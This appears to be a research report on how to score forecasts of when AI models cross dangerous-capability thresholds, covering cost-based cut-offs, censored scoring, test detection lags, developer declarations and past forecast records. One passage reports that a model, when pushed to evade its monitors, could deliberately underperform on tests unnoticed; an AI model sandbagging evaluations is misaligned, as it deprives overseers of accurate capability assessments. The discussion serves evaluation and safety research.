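Suppose safeguards cost $1 million for every month they run, and every month without them after a crossing causes a loss of $10 million. Being ready a month too early wastes $1 million. Being ready a month too late costs $9 million more than being ready on time. If C and L are now the monthly costs, and F(D) is the probability of a crossing by date D, the best date to be ready satisfies:

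$$F(D) = \frac{C}{L}$$

Postponing D by a month saves C but loses L if the crossing has already happened, so postponing stops being worthwhile once the chance of that exceeds the cost ratio. The cut-off therefore corresponds to a date. The forecast near the start, with 10% for the first quarter, 25% for the second and 30% for the third, had a median in mid-August, but with a cost ratio of 10%, the safeguards should be ready at the end of March.

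If the crossing comes in mid-May, safeguards ready in mid-August are three months late, which costs $27 million, and safeguards ready at the end of March are a month and a half early, which costs $1.5 million. If the crossing comes in mid-November, both are early, and the costs are $3 million for the August date and $7.5 million for the March date. Scoring both dates by their distance in months from the crossing would suit only a developer with a cost ratio of 50%.

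The calculation assumes that the developer doesn't notice the crossing. If it notices at once and starts building protections, it is unprotected for no longer than the build takes. If the build takes three months, a forecast that is a year late does no more harm than one that is three months late, so the penalty for lateness should stop growing at three months.

### Lead time and preparation time

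Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, study warnings of climate tipping points, where a system such as an ice sheet changes abruptly. They set the lead time against the time it takes to reach a decision plus the time before the action takes effect. For a developer that needs half a month to decide and three months to build, the comparison looks like this:

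| Lead time | Months unprotected |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 |
| 1 month | 2.5 |
| 2 months | 1.5 |
| 3.5 months | 0 |
| 12 months | 0 |

Each month of warning adds one month of protection, up to a lead time of three and a half months. OpenAI's public warnings, about one month ahead in biology and two in cybersecurity, would have been too late for this developer if it had started work on the day of the warning. A warning can also be early enough for one safeguard but too late for another, because replacing hardware takes longer than adding a rule about who can access the weights.

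Du Plessis and colleagues argue that nobody can measure the skill of a prediction with no time limit. OpenAI's warning of December 2025 gave no date, so no later result could have shown it to be wrong.

Lead time and accuracy about the date are separate qualities. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (2014), on a system that forecasts civil unrest, measures lead time from the forecast to the first news report of the event, and date accuracy as the gap between the predicted and actual dates. Measuring to the first report makes sense for a system meant to beat the news, but it would overstate the lead time of forecasts of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI confirmed 25 days after its first warning that Astra had reached Critical, but Astra may already have had the ability when the warning came, in which case the lead time was zero.

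The decision to act should depend on both how likely a crossing looks and how soon it would come. *Learning forecasts of rare stratospheric transitions from short simulations* (2021) finds that a higher probability usually goes with a shorter lead time, but neither determines the other. It therefore recommends an alarm rule that uses both. A developer whose build takes three months might act on a 15% chance of a crossing within four months, but wait on a 30% chance of one at least a year away.

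Taggart and colleagues worked out how the cut-off for rain warnings should change when a service can also warn a day earlier. They assumed that retracting an early warning was 15 times as bad as not giving one. With a cut-off of 25% at the usual time, the best cut-off a day earlier was 35% for the automated service and 40% for the meteorologists. A developer's public warnings might need a higher early cut-off for the same reason, but its private preparations might not, because it can drop them without embarrassment and reuse much of the work for a later model.

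Evaluators who compare forecasts made at different lead times should use the same events for each. Otherwise, one lead time could look better only because its events were easier to predict. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) estimates the value of power outage forecasts to utilities deciding when to send repair crews. It compares four lead times on the 71 periods that had forecasts at all four.

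### Scoring dates before a crossing has happened

At any time, many forecasts will be about crossings that haven't happened yet. Excluding these forecasts would bring back the forecaster's dilemma, because only crossings would count and early dates would look best. Treating the scoring date as the crossing date would reward anyone who happened to predict that date.

Medical statisticians have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They call such cases censored and handle them with methods from survival analysis. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) proposes censoring the forecast at the same date as the outcome. The evaluator puts all the forecast's probability after the scoring date into one category, "not yet", and then uses an ordinary proper score.

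Forecasts of a crossing by a particular date need nothing special. Once 30 June has passed without a crossing, a forecast of 35% by that date has a Brier score of 0.35², or 0.12. For a full distribution of dates, the CRPS on scoring date c is:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}_c = \int_0^{y} F(s)^2\,ds \;+\; \delta\int_y^{c}\left(1-F(s)\right)^2 ds$$

Here y is the crossing date, or c if there has been no crossing, and δ is 1 if the crossing has happened and 0 otherwise. For dates before the crossing, the penalty grows with the forecast probability that it has already happened, and for dates after, with the forecast probability that it has not.

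Suppose the forecaster who gave 10% to the first quarter and 25% to the second has a more sceptical rival, who gave 5% and 10%. If each spreads the probability evenly within a quarter, their scores on 30 June, in months, are:

| | Forecaster (35% by 30 June) | Rival (15% by 30 June) |
|---|---|---|
| No crossing by 30 June | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Crossing at the end of April | 1.11 | 1.57 |

The rival is ahead until a crossing happens, so a comparison of a few forecasts before the first crossing will usually favour sceptics. The score is still fair, because a crossing would lower the rival's score more and honest forecasts have the best expected score.

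No score can test what a forecast implied about dates after the day of scoring. If two forecasters agree up to 30 June, and one puts the remaining 65% probability in July while the other puts it in 2040, they get the same score on 30 June. Jonkers and colleagues give the example of a two-year patient study, which can't check a five-year prediction without extrapolating.

According to *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022), survival researchers have traditionally used concordance indices, which measure only whether a model puts events in the right order. A forecaster who ranked three companies' crossings correctly but dated all of them two years late would get a perfect score. *Position* (2025) argues against relying on such an index. It defines a score for censored data as proper if the true distribution has the best expected score whatever the pattern of censoring.

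Other methods give some cases extra weight to make up for those whose follow-up ended early. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, show how this can go wrong when follow-up ends on a fixed date, and propose a different Brier score for such cases. Capability forecasts scored on a set day have this kind of cutoff, and Jonkers and colleagues' method needs no extra weights for them.

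Yanagisawa's *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) adapted four common scores to censored data and proved them proper under certain conditions. Some versions need weights based on the true distribution of event times, which is unknown, so an evaluator might take the weights from the forecast itself. Jonkers and colleagues tested this shortcut in simulations that compared the true distribution with four others. Under one pattern of censoring, three of the five scores that used the shortcut ranked the true distribution last. Jonkers and colleagues' own scores ranked it first under all four patterns they tried.

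Another advantage of a fixed scoring date is that it can't depend on how close a model is to crossing. If scoring ends when a developer stops publishing test results because they are becoming alarming, the record will contain too few crossings and make sceptics' forecasts look more accurate than they are. Jonkers and colleagues warn that one generally can't tell from the data alone how large such a distortion is.

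## Deciding whether a threshold was really crossed

Even with a fixed scoring date, someone has to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold by then. The formulas so far assume the answer is known, but for dangerous capabilities it is a judgement, usually the developer's, and it can be late or wrong.

### The capability, the test result and the declaration

Suppose a forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would have a model at Critical in cybersecurity by 31 August 2026. The resolution depends on what the forecast was about:

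| Subject of the forecast | What settles it | Position on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| The capability | Whether a model can do what the definition describes | Probably yes |
| A test result | The score on a named test | Depends on the test |
| The declaration | The developer's announcement | No, because OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September |

The forecaster's Brier score is 0.16 if the question was about the capability and 0.36 if it was about the declaration, which came one day too late.

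A test result can also mislead. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can write exploits for known flaws. The company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Even without that problem, a perfect score would not have shown that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, which requires a model to find flaws that nobody knows about. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a harder set of challenges, on which Astra solved 39% of those rated Hard and none of those rated Elite. The same forecast about Astra could therefore be right or wrong depending on which test the question named.

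Declarations are the easiest of these to check, since outsiders only have to read an announcement. But forecasting a declaration means predicting how the developer will behave as well as what its model can do. The developer's safeguards have to match the model's capability, which nobody observes directly.

### Why tests detect a crossing late

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model the gap between what an AI system can do and what tests find. They put danger on a single scale and order the tests by the level of danger each can detect. A system always fails tests above its real level, and it may also fail some below it because the tests are imperfect. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it is a lower bound on the real level.

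If the threshold is at level y* and the model's real level is y, the probability that the tests detect the crossing is:

$$1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y} r(u)\,du\right)$$

Here r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. Only tests between the threshold and the model's real level can reveal the crossing, so a model that has only just crossed will almost certainly go unnoticed. With a constant sensitivity, the chance of detection rises like this:

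| Levels past the threshold | Sensitivity 0.5 | Sensitivity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 63% |
| 1 | 39% | 86% |
| 2 | 63% | 98% |
| 5 | 92% | Over 99.9% |

Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests whose results match these sensitivities. Danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and rises by one level per time step. When the tests detect the crossing at all, the weaker set lags by an average of 1.5 steps and the stronger one by 0.5.

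The lag depends mostly on the tests just above the threshold. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 at level 6 and above, the chance of never detecting the crossing is about 40% with the weaker tests and 10% with the stronger ones. If the threshold lies above the drop, the chance is over 80% with either set. The highest thresholds probably have this weakness, because evaluators have had little reason to build tests for abilities that no model has shown.

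In the model, competition makes the problem worse because companies in a hurry spend less on new tests. In one simulation, heavy early spending makes the estimates increasingly accurate at first. Then the AI models become too capable for the tests to measure well, and the error grows sharply just past the threshold. A large jump between AI models makes it easier to detect that the new one has crossed the threshold, but by then it is well beyond the level at which the safeguards were due.

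A model might also fail a test on purpose. When testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that it could deliberately underperform without being noticed. This doesn't show that Astra would do so without being pushed, and in other tests OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. Still, evaluators have less reason to treat a low score as evidence of low capability.

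Even a prompt test result may not lead to a prompt declaration that a threshold was crossed. Bova and colleagues warn that staff facing a deadline may dismiss early signs of danger as false positives and put their effort into justifying the dismissal.

The model excludes false positives, which real tests can produce. It also has not been fitted to actual evaluations, because published results don't show how sensitive the tests are. The lags above are illustrations, and nobody can yet convert them into months.

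### What undetected crossings do to the scores

Suppose 30% of models cross a threshold and tests catch 70% of the crossings. Then 21% of the forecasts resolve "yes". One forecaster correctly says 30% every time and another says 21%. These are their expected Brier scores:

| Forecast | Scored on test results | Scored on actual crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0.166 | 0.218 |
| 30% | 0.174 | 0.210 |

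The forecaster who is wrong about the models gets the better score. Weather forecasters have the same problem when observations are faulty. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, explains that proper scoring rules then favour good forecasts of the observations rather than of the truth, and that scores change with the quality of the observations. If better tests caught 90% of crossings, the score of the forecaster who says 30% would worsen from 0.174 to 0.198, even though the forecasts were just as good.

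A developer with a cut-off of 25% would act on the forecast of 30% and ignore the one of 21%. If it chose its forecaster by the test-based scores, it would have no protections in place for any crossing. It could correct the lower forecasts by dividing them by 0.7, which turns 21% back into 30%. This works only if the tests are equally likely to catch every crossing, but they probably catch a smaller share of the narrow ones.

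Tests that miss crossings also lower the measured net benefit. In the example of 100 forecasts with a 10% cut-off, the developer had 12 hits and 3 misses. If tests catch 70% of crossings, on average 3.6 of those hits will be counted as false alarms and 0.9 of the misses as correct negatives. The measured net benefit then falls from 0.089 to 0.049. The hit rate stays at 80%, because hits and misses shrink by the same proportion.

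That stability disappears if the developer tests some models harder than others. A developer will probably examine a model more closely if it takes the forecast about that model seriously. If its tests catch 90% of crossings among the models it acted on and 30% among the rest, the measured hit rate rises to 92%, because most of the crossings it failed to act on go undetected.

### When "cannot rule out" counts as a crossing

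A cautious developer might declare a crossing whenever it can't rule one out. Suppose 30% of models cross the threshold, and the developer declares a crossing for all of them and for a fifth of the rest. The share of questions that resolve "yes" is then 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70, or 44%. A forecaster who always says 44% has an expected Brier score of 0.246, while one who correctly says 30% has a worse score of 0.266. Forecasters can therefore improve their scores by overstating the probability of a crossing, whereas undetected crossings let them do so by understating it.

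The two errors can also cancel out in the total. Suppose 30% of models cross the threshold, tests miss 30% of those crossings, and the developer wrongly declares a crossing for about 13% of the other models. Then 30% of forecasts resolve "yes", which matches the true rate. But 30% of those "yes" rulings are wrong, so readers still can't tell from the record which forecasters can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

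If "cannot rule out" both triggers safeguards and resolves the forecast, every precaution counts as a hit, and the developer can never have a false alarm, however low its cut-off. The solution is to record the precaution as a decision and leave the forecast unresolved until better evidence arrives. OpenAI made this possible for Astra by announcing its precautions in August and the crossing separately in September. Anthropic's early protections for Claude Opus 4 should likewise count as a decision, not a crossing.

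### Who gains from a "yes"

A developer that declares a crossing has to pay for stronger safeguards and may face a delay, so it has a reason to demand more evidence before saying "yes". Bova and colleagues expect competition to shorten testing time as well. If a developer declared only half of the crossings its tests detected, 10.5% of forecasts in the earlier example would resolve "yes", and the best-scoring forecast would fall to the same figure.

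Companies also have reasons to declare a crossing. A company that has already built the safeguards gives up little by admitting that it needs them, and it avoids blame for hiding a danger that later becomes public. A high rating can also advertise the model's capabilities to security teams. The pressure to withhold is therefore probably strongest when a crossing is unexpected and the safeguards aren't ready, which is also when a miss does the most harm.

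Ambiguous evidence is a bigger problem when the developer scores its own forecasts. Suppose it gave a crossing a 5% chance and the evidence is ambiguous. Its Brier score is 0.0025 if it rules "no" and 0.9025 if it rules "yes". A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only when the forecaster can't influence the resolution.

### When the threshold changes before the scoring date

Developers revise their frameworks often enough to affect forecasts that run for a year or more. Anthropic's weapons threshold, for example, no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, so a forecast about it could resolve differently under the 2025 and 2026 versions.

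Organisers can annul such a question, as they did with one about AI persuasion, but annulment can distort the record if developers tend to change thresholds that their models are close to crossing. Suppose a forecaster gives ten models a 30% chance each, and three cross. If the developer removes the threshold before ruling on two of those three, and those two questions are annulled, eight forecasts remain and only one resolves "yes". The forecaster was perfectly calibrated, but the record now shows crossings 12.5% of the time, less than half the forecast rate.

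It is safer to copy the developer's definition into the question and resolve it on that wording, even if the developer later abandons the definition. The evidence can then be hard to get, because a developer that drops a threshold may also stop running the tests for it, and outsiders may not have enough access to run them.

### Safeguards that prevent the confirming harm

Some forecasts are about harm instead of capability, such as whether criminals will use a model in a major cyberattack. These forecasts can look wrong because they led someone to prevent the harm. Suppose the chance of an attack is 20% without safeguards, and a developer that hears this forecast adds safeguards that prevent nine in ten attacks, lowering the chance to 2%. The 20% forecast then has an expected Brier score of 0.052, which is worse than the 0.020 for a 2% forecast, even though a 2% forecast would have given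 the developer little reason to add the safeguards.

The forecaster could instead predict what would happen without safeguards, but that forecast can be scored only if the developer does nothing. That would usually be because the forecast was low, so the highest forecasts would rarely be scored.

Testing the capability with the safeguards off avoids much of this. A tester who leaves them on measures the safeguards along with the capability and may report that a dangerous model is harmless. This matters for a model like Astra, which refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cybersecurity restrictions, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A separate classifier is simple to remove, but if the developer has trained the model itself to refuse, the tester needs a version without that training.

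### An outside check on a declaration

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's models, with their cybersecurity safeguards disabled, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim was to find out whether a model could discover and carry out an attack by itself on a network with no planted way in. AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

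Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | OpenAI's rating | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. The results are good evidence for this because the test divided the models the same way OpenAI's ratings did. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for the true success rate.

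The larger uncertainty is how well the test matches the definition. Zero Energy resembles the part of the definition about new attacks on hardened targets, but it is only one simulated network. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The test is weaker evidence on the other part, which covers exploits for many real systems.

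AISI published its results three months after OpenAI's declaration, too late to guide the original decision about safeguards, but they could still correct a forecaster's record. Zero Energy also shows how quickly a test can stop being informative. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI's chief executive wrote of the much harder Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Now that a model has solved it in every run, the test can't measure any further improvement in the next one.

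Naming an outside resolver in advance would stop the developer from ruling on its own forecasts. The resolver would still depend on the developer for early access and for a version of the model without safeguards. It would also need to decide beforehand what evidence it will accept. A resolver that required a solved Elite challenge from Irregular would have ruled that Astra was not Critical, while one that used Zero Energy would probably have ruled that it was.

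### Resolving with a probability

When the evidence is unclear, a resolver can give a probability that the model crossed. If this probability is r, a forecast of p receives the weighted average of its two possible Brier scores:

$$r(1-p)^2 + (1-r)p^2$$

Suppose 30% of models cross the threshold, and a test that catches 70% of crossings finds nothing in a particular model. The chance that the model crossed anyway is 0.09/0.79, or 11%, so a developer with a cut-off of 10% should keep its safeguards despite the clean test result. Resolving the forecast at 11% instead of "no" also restores the correct order in the earlier example. The forecaster who says 30% then has an average score of 0.210, and the one who says 21% has 0.218.

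Net benefit can use the same probabilities. If the developer acted on a model and the resolver gives an 80% probability that it crossed the threshold, the model counts as 0.8 of a hit and 0.2 of a false alarm.

Calculating the 11% requires knowing that 30% of models cross the threshold. If the resolver takes the 30% from the forecaster, the forecast affects its own score. If the resolver has strong opinions, forecasters can also improve their scores by predicting those opinions. Using several independent resolvers who have not seen the forecasts would reduce both risks, but they could all still be relying on the same weak tests.

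### Correcting the score for missed crossings

An evaluator can also keep the yes-or-no resolutions and adjust the score. Ferro gives a general method for doing this when outcomes fall into categories, and applies corrections of this kind to forecasts of tornadoes and of ice forming on aircraft. For a test that catches a share s of crossings and never raises a false positive, a corrected Brier score is:

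$$\text{after "yes": } \frac{(1-p)^2 - (1-s)p^2}{s} \qquad\qquad \text{after "no": } p^2$$

The correction makes the score after a real crossing average (1 − p)², counting both the crossings the test catches and those it misses. If the test catches 70% of real crossings (s = 70%), a forecast of 30% scores 0.66 after a "yes" and 0.09 after a "no". Since 21% of forecasts resolve "yes", its average is 0.210, the same as if everyone knew which models had crossed. A forecast of 21% averages 0.218, which is slightly worse because lower scores are better.

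Individual scores can look strange. A forecast of 100% scores −0.43 after a "yes", better than a perfect score, because the scores for detected crossings have to offset the penalties for missed ones. The correction also makes the score noisier. If tests catch only 20% of crossings, the formula divides by 0.2, so each "yes" has a very large effect on a short record.

The evaluator also has to know s. Bova and colleagues call for experiments to check how well individual tests are calibrated, but measuring s directly requires models already known to have crossed the threshold, and hardly any exist for the highest thresholds. A wrong value can create a new bias. If the evaluator assumes that s is 70% when the tests actually catch 90% of crossings, a forecast of 39% gets the best corrected score, although only 30% of models cross.

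An evaluator who is unsure of s, the share of crossings that the tests catch, can calculate the scores for several values and check whether the ranking changes. If 21% of a long series of forecasts resolved "yes", the forecaster who said 30% scores better than the one who said 21% only if the tests catch less than about 82% of crossings.

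## How the forecasts made so far fare under each score

Few public forecasts about dangerous AI capabilities have had a probability, a date and a result. The most useful set comes from AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, it asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. It received usable answers from 421 people, who could skip any question.

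The research group Epoch AI analysed the results. AI Digest had recruited most respondents through its newsletter and X. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI thinks the respondents were more optimistic about the speed of AI progress than almost anyone else. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how a developer or a panel of superforecasters would have done.

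### Five benchmark scores

Respondents forecast the best score any model would achieve on five tests. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research, and a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution. SWE-bench Verified has problems from real Python software, Cybench has capture-the-flag hacking tasks, OSWorld has simple computer tasks, and FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) forecast three of the same scores statistically. The researchers were connected with Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models. They extended the trend in the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and then estimated the test score a model with a given rating would get.

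| Test | Best score given to respondents | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

On the four tests with percentage scores, the survey medians were off by 10.1 points on average. A forecast of no progress would have been off by 39.9 points, so respondents foresaw most of the rise. Pimpale and colleagues did slightly better than the survey on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but much worse on RE-Bench. They had based their RE-Bench forecast on runs in which testers made little effort to get the best out of the models, and had warned that the forecast might be too low.

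The nearly perfect FrontierMath median was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored about 24% on the test, where the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The median of the two groups combined happened to be 40%.

The o3 announcement also affected how skilled forecasters looked. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 on the survey's leaderboard, but 8th among the 138 people who answered before the announcement. A fair ranking has to compare people who had the same information.

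Old information probably contributed to the large error on Cybench too. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) that they told respondents the best score was 35% because they didn't know the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, their median would have been 72%, which would have halved the error. Epoch AI found two other likely causes in respondents' written explanations. Some didn't extend the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny.

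### What the benchmark errors would have cost

Judging the decisions requires assuming a score at which a developer would act, because none of these scores is a capability threshold. If a developer had planned to prepare safeguards for a Cybench score of 70%, both the survey median and the forecast by Pimpale and colleagues would have led to a miss. If it had planned to act at 85% on SWE-bench Verified, both would have led to a false alarm.

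The survey's errors on the four percentage tests add up to 40.4 points. A threshold set within 33.3 of those points would have led to a miss, and one set within the other 7.1 would have led to a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, false alarms make up only about 2% of the weighted total.

A developer with those costs should have asked for the 90% quantile instead of the median, but even that might not have been enough on Cybench. Respondents gave 130 valid 80% intervals for that test, and 30% of them did not contain the result, presumably because most of those were too low. Over all five tests, about 81% of the 684 intervals contained the result, very close to the 80% expected of well-calibrated intervals. But the intervals cover only five results, so this is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems.

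Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when a model would score 1 on RE-Bench. Their best guess was around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model had passed that score by the end of 2025, so a developer who relied on the best guess would have planned to be ready about a year too late.

The interval would have been more useful to a cautious developer. It leaves a 2.5% chance of a date before August 2025, so a developer with a cost ratio of 2.5% should have had its safeguards ready by then. That was a reasonable date, even though the interval spans almost eight years.

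### OpenAI's risk levels

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would report a higher risk level in each of four areas by 31 December 2025. The levels described models before any safeguards:

| Area | Level at the time | Level in the question | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium | High | 30% | Yes |
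| Persuasion | Medium | High | 40% | Annulled, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The first two rises were in autonomy, which OpenAI rated Medium in its *o3-mini system card* soon after the survey closed, and cybersecurity, which it rated Medium in its *Deep research System Card* (2025) on 25 February. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology and chemistry in July, when it released ChatGPT Agent.

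Only the rise to High would have triggered safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which applied during the survey, the company could deploy a model rated Medium. A model rated High needed tighter security, and OpenAI had to reduce the remaining risk to Medium before deploying it. A rise from Low to Medium triggered only internal procedures. OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels in April 2025, saying they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work".

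*ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards* points out that ChatGPT Agent was the first release OpenAI justified by relying on its safeguards, instead of arguing only that the model lacked dangerous capabilities.

The following scores are our own calculations from the survey medians, not Epoch AI's:

| Score | All three rises | Only the rise to High |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Brier score | 0.258 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy with a 50% cut-off | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
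| Net benefit with a cut-off below 30% | 1 | 1 |
| Net benefit with a cut-off from 30% to just under 60% | 0.67 | 0 |
| Bounded Brier score for cut-offs from 5% to 20% | 0 | 0 |

The medians had a slightly worse Brier score than forecasting 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. But a developer with a cut-off of 10% would have acted on all three forecasts and been right each time. With a cut-off of 40%, it would have missed the only rise that required safeguards.

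No forecaster could have beaten a policy of always acting. The levels rose in all three areas, so a false alarm was impossible and that policy has a net benefit of 1 at every cut-off. The Brier skill score is undefined, because its formula divides by the Brier score of a base-rate forecast, which is 0 when the base rate is 100%.

The three results are also compatible with good forecasts. If the probabilities were exactly right and the rises were independent, all three results would occur together about 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.65). The expected mean Brier score would be 0.226, so the actual score of 0.258 is only slightly worse.

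The score depends heavily on the ruling on the weapons question. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to annul it because OpenAI had changed its categories, but the organisers eventually resolved it "yes". Without it, the mean Brier score would be 0.141 and accuracy would be two out of two.

### Was 30% high enough to act on?

In the illustrative calculation for biological weapons, the cut-off for safeguards that caused no delay was between 2.7% and 10%, so a forecast of 30% would have justified them. It would also have justified safeguards that caused a three-month delay, but only if they averted almost all of the loss.

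OpenAI's wording suggests a higher cut-off. In its April 2025 framework, the company says it will start work on safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. If "likely" means more than 50%, a developer who relied on the survey would have waited. So would one who relied on the forecasting site Metaculus, where nine people gave the same question a combined probability of 40% (Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024)).

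OpenAI had better information than the survey's respondents. In its February report on deep research, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross that threshold soon. That statement gave the public almost five months' notice before ChatGPT Agent, while the June warning gave one month. This would have been enough time for a developer who needed three and a half months to decide and build. But like the later warning about cybersecurity, the February statement gave neither a probability nor a date.

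### Biology forecasts that were too low

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about AI and epidemics. It asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at solving problems with laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that o3 had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

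Measured by distance, the forecast was off by more than four and a half years. The consequences for a developer could have been much smaller, because the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested o3 and found that the capability had already arrived. A developer who had relied on the forecast would then have been unprotected only until it had built the safeguards.

The illustrative calculation for biological weapons used the same experts' estimates of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic: 0.3% at present, 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, and 0.4% with safeguards and DNA screening. But the 0.4% comes from a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The risk in that scenario was 1.25% without the measures, which also included keeping the models' weights private.

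Together they avert 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of added risk, which is 89%, not 92%. Correcting this raises the calculation's lowest cut-off only from 2.7% to 2.8%.

Nobody can check these risk estimates soon. If no such epidemic happens in 2028, a forecast of 0.3% will have a Brier score of 0.00001 and a forecast of 1.5% will have a score of 0.0002. Both scores are almost perfect, yet a developer with a cut-off of 1% would act only on the second forecast.

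### Biology forecasts that were too high

A later survey by the institute produced the opposite error. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an eight-week randomised trial with 153 novices. Everyone could use the internet, but only one group could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some without their biological safeguards. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete three core laboratory tasks.

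| | Internet only | Internet and language models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The superforecasters' median forecasts were much closer than the virologists' to both success rates. But the gap between the two medians was only slightly larger for the virologists than for the superforecasters. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how well novices would do in a laboratory, with or without AI. Parry and colleagues caution that the comparison between groups is noisy.

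The models may still have helped people in the trial. If the two groups were about the same size, only about five people succeeded without language models and four with them. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −9 to +6 percentage points. That excludes the 15-point rise forecasters expected, but not a 6-point rise, which would nearly double the success rate.

Learning the result would not have changed most developers' decisions. Sixty-five of the forecasters answered a second survey after seeing it, and their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 left them unchanged. Only a developer with a cut-off between 0.2% and 0.3% would have acted on the first median but not the second.

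A larger effect would have mattered more. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. But the forecasters expected only 7% to succeed with language models in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts could prove too low if the forecasters overcorrected for their first mistake.

### Why the errors run in opposite directions

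The two biology surveys measured different abilities. The virology test has written questions, while the novices had to do the laboratory work by hand. A model could give better advice than a virologist and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask or can't perform the next step. Forecasters could therefore underestimate AI on the test and overestimate it in the laboratory.

The timing may have contributed too. Participants in the first study answered before o3 matched the virologists. Active Site contacted the institute about the trial in August 2025, after that result was public. Some forecasters may therefore have taken the result as a sign that the models would also help novices in the laboratory.

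The answer to the question about OpenAI's High level depended on the company's judgement as well as the model's ability. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI said it was taking a precaution and did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Some respondents may have given a low probability because they doubted that models would help novices. They could have been right about the models available that summer and still lost points because they didn't anticipate OpenAI's caution.

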